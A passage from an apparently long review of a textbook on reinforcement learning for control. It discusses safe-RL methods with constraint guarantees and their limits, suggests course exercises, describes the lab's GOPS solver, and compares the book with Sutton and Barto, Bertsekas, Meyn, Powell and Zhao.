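The controller in the last row ignored the constraints and often violated them, which confirms that the constraints mattered. Feasible policy iteration was the only method with no violations on any of the four tasks. Its returns were close to those of a constrained MPC controller on three of them. On lane keeping, its return fell below MPC's by about a quarter of the gap between MPC and a random policy. SAC-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return on that task, also without violations.

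The percentages are consistent with only 15 to 24 starting states per task, and the researchers trained each method with three random seeds, so the zeros are good evidence against frequent failures but only weak evidence against rare ones. On four robot navigation tasks with more state variables, violations came close to zero but did not disappear.

### Exploring safely on the real system

Feasible policy iteration doesn't guarantee safety during training, which is acceptable in a simulator. For learning on the real system, the 2026 paper on safe exploration starts from an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. An action is permissible only if every state in that set is safe and has at least one permissible action. The feasible zone is the set of all permissible state-action pairs.

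The algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, repeats two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Collect data inside that zone and use it to rule out some of the possible next states, including those outside the zone.

The researchers can use the data to draw conclusions about untried actions because they assume Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much the next state can change when the state and action change slightly. A more accurate model permits a larger zone, which yields more data. The process stops when neither the model nor the zone can improve.

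Yang and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator (a point that the controller pushes along a line), a pendulum and a unicycle, and reported no constraint violations. For the first two, they compared the explored zone with the largest zone possible under the true model. With the default settings, the method recovered all of the largest zone in eight iterations for the double integrator, but only 52 per cent in fourteen for the pendulum.

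The method stayed safe in these tests, but how much it learned depended heavily on prior knowledge. When the researchers set the Lipschitz constant of the double integrator to 2.0, rather than its true value of 1.73, the method recovered about 1 per cent of the largest zone. When they removed the small region in which the initial model was exact, it recovered 0.04 per cent.

The researchers recommend starting with a constant that is too high and lowering it gradually without going below the true value. But an engineer who doesn't know the true value can't be sure when to stop. If the constant is too low, the algorithm may rule out what the system will actually do, and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

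### What the guarantees assume

All these methods depend on a model or data that represent the system correctly. Ma and colleagues assume an exact model and the existence of a control invariant set, a set of states that the controller can always keep the system inside. They acknowledge that the set their constraint describes usually isn't control invariant, but say that the constraint still enlarges the feasible region in practice.

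Small modelling errors matter near the boundary. In the braking experiment of the feasibility paper, the formula v²/(2a) gives a stopping distance of 5 m from 10 m/s. But the simulation moves the car at its starting speed throughout each time step, so the car needs 5.5 m to stop. A car 5.2 m from the obstacle therefore passes the test and still crashes. Adding half a step of travel to the stopping distance would correct this.

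Neural networks weaken the guarantees further. The proofs for feasible policy iteration require exact tables and cover only deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions. For continuous tasks, the researchers use a network that estimates γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. Because a network rarely outputs exactly zero, the researchers count a state as feasible when the estimate is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a state that leads to a violation after 230 steps passes this test even if the estimate is perfect. They argue that the threshold is valid when a system that can avoid violations for a limited time can avoid them forever. That condition is plausible for a car that comes to a stop, but less plausible for a system that drifts slowly towards a limit.

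In the later feasibility paper, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the system may leave a learned region because of limited data, imperfect training and finite network size. Formally verifying the network can restore the guarantee that the system stays inside, but this requires too much computation as the number of state variables grows. They call this an open problem.

Disturbances can also cause a safety violation. Suppose the car from the first braking example has 12 m of clear road and needs 10 m to stop, so it passes the test. If a wet patch reduces its braking from 5 to 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m and crashes.

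The group's answer is to plan for the worst case. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, whose first author is Zeyang Li, treat disturbances as an opponent. They look for the states from which some policy stays safe whatever the opponent does. Their algorithm trains one policy for the task and another for safety, along with two adversary networks that attack reward and safety. They report persistent safety in benchmark tests with and without these attacks. The designer still has to set the range of disturbances, and a wider range leaves fewer states in which the controller may operate. (In this paper safe means h(x) ≥ 0, so readers who come from the book need to reverse the sign.)

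None of these methods checks whether h describes the right danger. If h only requires the distance to an obstacle to stay above zero, a car may spin as long as it misses the obstacle. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from another group at Tsinghua, needed a much more detailed h for swerving on slippery roads in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*. They model the car and the obstacle as rectangles, calculate the margin between them, and combine it with a stability limit based on tyre forces, sideslip and rotation. They then use the learned reachability function as a cost in a CMDP, which shows that a designer can use a detailed h without adopting Li's hard constraint.

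One of the grid worlds in the feasible policy iteration paper shows why this choice matters. The agent must press a button to disable an interruption before continuing to the goal. Leike and colleagues designed the original task, in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), to test whether an agent would do the opposite and leave its interruption enabled, as they wanted. The same algorithm could enforce either rule, and its violation rate would not show whether the designer had chosen the right one.

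## Teaching from the book and how readers have received it

The book is based on the graduate course "Reinforcement Learning and Control", which Tsinghua University lists among the courses Li teaches in English. In the launch notice *新书推荐*, Li describes consulting specialists from industry and academia and aiming for a practical, concise textbook that covers the field. Li hopes readers will learn to design algorithms and use them on real industrial control problems. The book goes from principles to the main algorithms to a typical example, roughly as a lecturer would plan a week of teaching.

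Public syllabuses from other universities that assign the book are hard to find. This is only weak evidence about how many lecturers use it, because departments often keep reading lists behind a login. But some courses on nearly the same subject do not use it.

The course closest to Li's book is DISC's *Reinforcement Learning for Control* (2026), a Dutch graduate course scheduled for spring 2027. It treats a policy as a feedback controller, relates RL to MPC, covers constraints and actuator limits, and ends with drones and road traffic. Students must read *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the standard RL textbook in computer science. The recommended reading includes Bertsekas but not Li. In Beijing, BIMSA's *Modern control theory* (2025) goes from linear quadratic control and MPC to deep RL. Its references are Bertsekas, Sutton and Barto, and a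 set of lecture notes. Li's book is not listed, although the lecturer received a doctorate in 2022 from Tsinghua, Li's university.

Zoran Gajic, who taught *Reinforcement Learning for Engineers* at Rutgers in 2023, told students that no textbook covered the material. The course focused on approximate dynamic programming. Li's book had come out that April, but it would have fit the course only partly, because Gajic avoided both tables and neural networks, and Li relies on one or the other in most chapters. Li's book may also be missing from Gajic's reading list only because the list was old, as it includes nothing published after 2020.

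### Using the code in a course

The publisher's code repository has six folders of Python code covering Chapters 3 to 9, with Chapters 3 and 4 sharing one folder. A student installs the software package manager conda, creates the required environment with one command, then runs the main or plot script in a folder. A lecturer can therefore use a single example in an existing course.

Release v1.0 contains the code as published in the book, without later fixes. Springer also published a correction to the book in January 2024, which lecturers with a 2023 copy should read before setting problems from that copy.

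The contents list for the first four chapters has sections for examples and references but none for exercises, so lecturers will probably need to write their own. The sequence of exercises suggested below is not Li's and would take about ten weeks at one exercise every two weeks.

1. **Cleaning robot (Chapters 3 and 4).** Run Monte Carlo, SARSA and Q-learning for the same number of steps, each with ten random seeds, and plot the average return and its spread. Then change the exploration rate and repeat. Students can check their results against Li's own comparison of the three methods in Chapter 4.
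2. **Car on a grid road (Chapter 5).** Before running anything, predict how many passes value iteration needs to cut its error by a factor of a thousand. Each pass multiplies the worst error by at most γ, so 66 passes are enough with γ = 0.9, and 688 with γ = 0.99. Then count the actual passes and time both value iteration and policy iteration.
3. **Actor-critic with and without a baseline (Chapters 6 and 7).** Start on paper with a policy that picks one of two actions with equal probability, where the actions return 12 and 10. The policy has one parameter θ, and the first action has probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), so the gradient samples are 0.5 × 12 = 6 and −0.5 × 10 = −5. Their mean is 0.5. Subtracting a baseline of 11 from the returns makes both samples 0.5, which leaves the mean unchanged and removes all the noise. Then measure how much noise the baseline removes in the code, where the returns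 are less tidy.
4. **Vehicle tracking (Chapter 8).** Train the policy, then change the tyre stiffness of the simulated car by 10, 20 and 40 per cent without retraining, and plot the tracking cost. Next, make stiffness an input to the policy, vary it during training, and test again.
5. **Emergency braking (Chapter 9).** Start the car from a grid of speeds and distances and mark where the trained policy crashes. Draw the stopping-distance curve on the same plot, and count only the crashes from states where the car had room to stop.

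The last exercise is the most useful one for a control class, because a raw crash count mixes bad policies with impossible starting points.

### GOPS, the laboratory's solver

The book's scripts are small teaching examples. For larger projects, iDLab's version of the repository points users to GOPS (General Optimal control Problems Solver), an open-source package the lab developed for industrial control. The lab refers GOPS users to Li's book for technical details. GOPS covers the book's main categories (model-based and model-free, direct and indirect) and has training algorithms for state constraints and uncertain models.

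The first example in the GOPS guide is an inverted double pendulum, two linked rods that the controller has to keep upright. One command trains a policy by finite-horizon ADP and another tests it. A student can run both commands without understanding what they do, so it makes sense to assign GOPS work after the exercises on Chapters 8 and 9.

Control departments may benefit most from GOPS's link to Simulink, the block-diagram simulator that many of them already use. GOPS converts a Simulink model into a training environment and sends the learned policy back to Simulink for testing and deployment. A student could train a controller for the department's existing crane or motor model without rewriting its equations in Python. This feature requires Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security updates in October 2024, so it is best kept in a separate Python environment.

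GOPS has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. But iDLab also asks commercial users to contact the laboratory, and other users to include an acknowledgement in their work. A company should find out what iDLab expects before building a product on GOPS.

### Reviews and citations

Ronald Ortner's notice in *Mathematical Reviews* is the only signed review that Springer quotes. The two quoted sentences describe the book without praising or criticising it. In one, Ortner writes that two introductory chapters briefly sketch the history of RL and set out its basic principles. The other is about the final chapter and mentions transfer learning (reusing what an agent learned on one task for another), which is not in the publisher's list of topics.

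As of September 2025, about two and a half years after publication, Semantic Scholar listed 76 citations of the book. At least six of the ten citing papers on the first page of results come from Li's group, including work on safe exploration, smoother control networks and vehicle state estimation. Two of the six date from 2022, before the book came out. A seventh paper extends DSAC, an algorithm the group developed.

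The other three show that the book has readers in quite different fields:

- a method for adjusting train timetables across an urban rail network as demand changes
- a system for charging electric vehicles in dense housing, combined with solar panels and batteries
- a medical dialogue system in which several agents divide up the work of diagnosis

The first page isn't a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for all 76. It's also hard to tell from a citation what the researchers took from the book. The rail researchers used soft actor-critic, which they could have learned from many sources, and their abstract doesn't mention ADP or hard state constraints, the subjects of Li's most distinctive chapters. The citations show that researchers outside Tsinghua know the book, but not that they have adopted its methods.

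### How it compares with other textbooks

A reader who wants to learn RL for control has several good alternatives, most of them free. Li's e-book costs about €90 at Lehmanns, a German bookseller, although the code is free.

| | Best for | Mathematics | State constraints | Exercises | Free access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li | training a policy from a model, with hard limits | graduate level, with convergence proofs | most of a chapter | coded examples | code only |
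| Sutton and Barto | learning the basic ideas of RL | basic probability | not a main topic | throughout | whole book |
| Bertsekas (2025) | improving a controller by planning online | dynamic programming, few proofs | through MPC and constrained rollout | with solutions | whole book |
| Meyn | understanding why algorithms converge or fail | calculus and matrix algebra, then Markov chains | no separate section | in eight of ten chapters | online version |
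| Powell | modelling business and logistics decisions | probability and statistics | no separate chapter | more than 370 | three draft chapters |
| Zhao | a careful mathematical introduction | linear algebra and probability | not a main topic | questions with answers | whole book |

Sutton and Barto's textbook is still the best starting point for someone new to RL. The University of Waterloo lists the second edition (2018) as freely available online. Even Gajic, who taught the subject from a control perspective, used the first six chapters to introduce the terminology. But the book doesn't cover how to keep a car out of states from which it can't stop.

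Bertsekas's 2025 course textbook suits an engineer who already has a usable controller. One of its main methods is rollout, which tries each possible action in simulation, follows the existing controller from there, and picks the action with the best total. The constrained version also rejects actions that lead to constraint violations. The first chapter is a self-contained foundation, so a lecturer can go on from it to MPC, adaptive control or neural networks. Bertsekas also provides slides and twelve recorded lectures from the 2025 course.

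Meyn's *Control Systems and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) goes deeper into why learning algorithms work. Meyn begins each algorithm with an ideal differential equation and then designs updates that approximate it. In the first half, the learner explores with deterministic signals such as sine waves, so students need no advanced probability until the second half. Peking University includes an online version in the recommended reading for an RL course.

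Meyn is also sceptical about learning from scratch on a system while controlling it. In the preface, he calls this unlikely to succeed "outside very special cases such as online advertising". Readers who plan to train on a real machine have reason to weigh this against Li's proposal for simultaneous online training and implementation. But Li's group requires a partly known model before it lets a controller explore, so the two disagree less than they first appear to.

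Powell's *Reinforcement Learning and Stochastic Optimization* (2022) is by far the longest of these books, at 1,100 pages. Powell groups all methods for making decisions over time into four classes: simple rules with adjustable parameters, optimisation models with adjustable parameters, value functions, and lookahead methods such as MPC. The applications include energy, health and supply chains, so the book suits warehouse management better than vehicle control. The "diary" problem is an unusually good teaching device, in which students choose a problem of their own in the first chapter and return to it at the end of every later one.

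For new students, the most direct competitor to Li's book is *Mathematical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* by Shiyu Zhao, which Springer published outside China in January 2025. It is free to download and comes with lecture videos in Chinese and English. By September 2025 the videos had more than two million views, and the book had more than 12,000 stars on GitHub. Free access must account for some of that popularity. Zhao also offers teachers the slides' source files on request, according to the page for *Mathematical Foundation of Reinforcement Learning*.

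Zhao focuses on fundamental concepts and classical algorithms, which overlap mostly with Li's first seven chapters. A control department could therefore teach the first half of a course from Zhao, or from Sutton and Barto, at no cost to students, and the second half from Li's Chapters 8 and 9.
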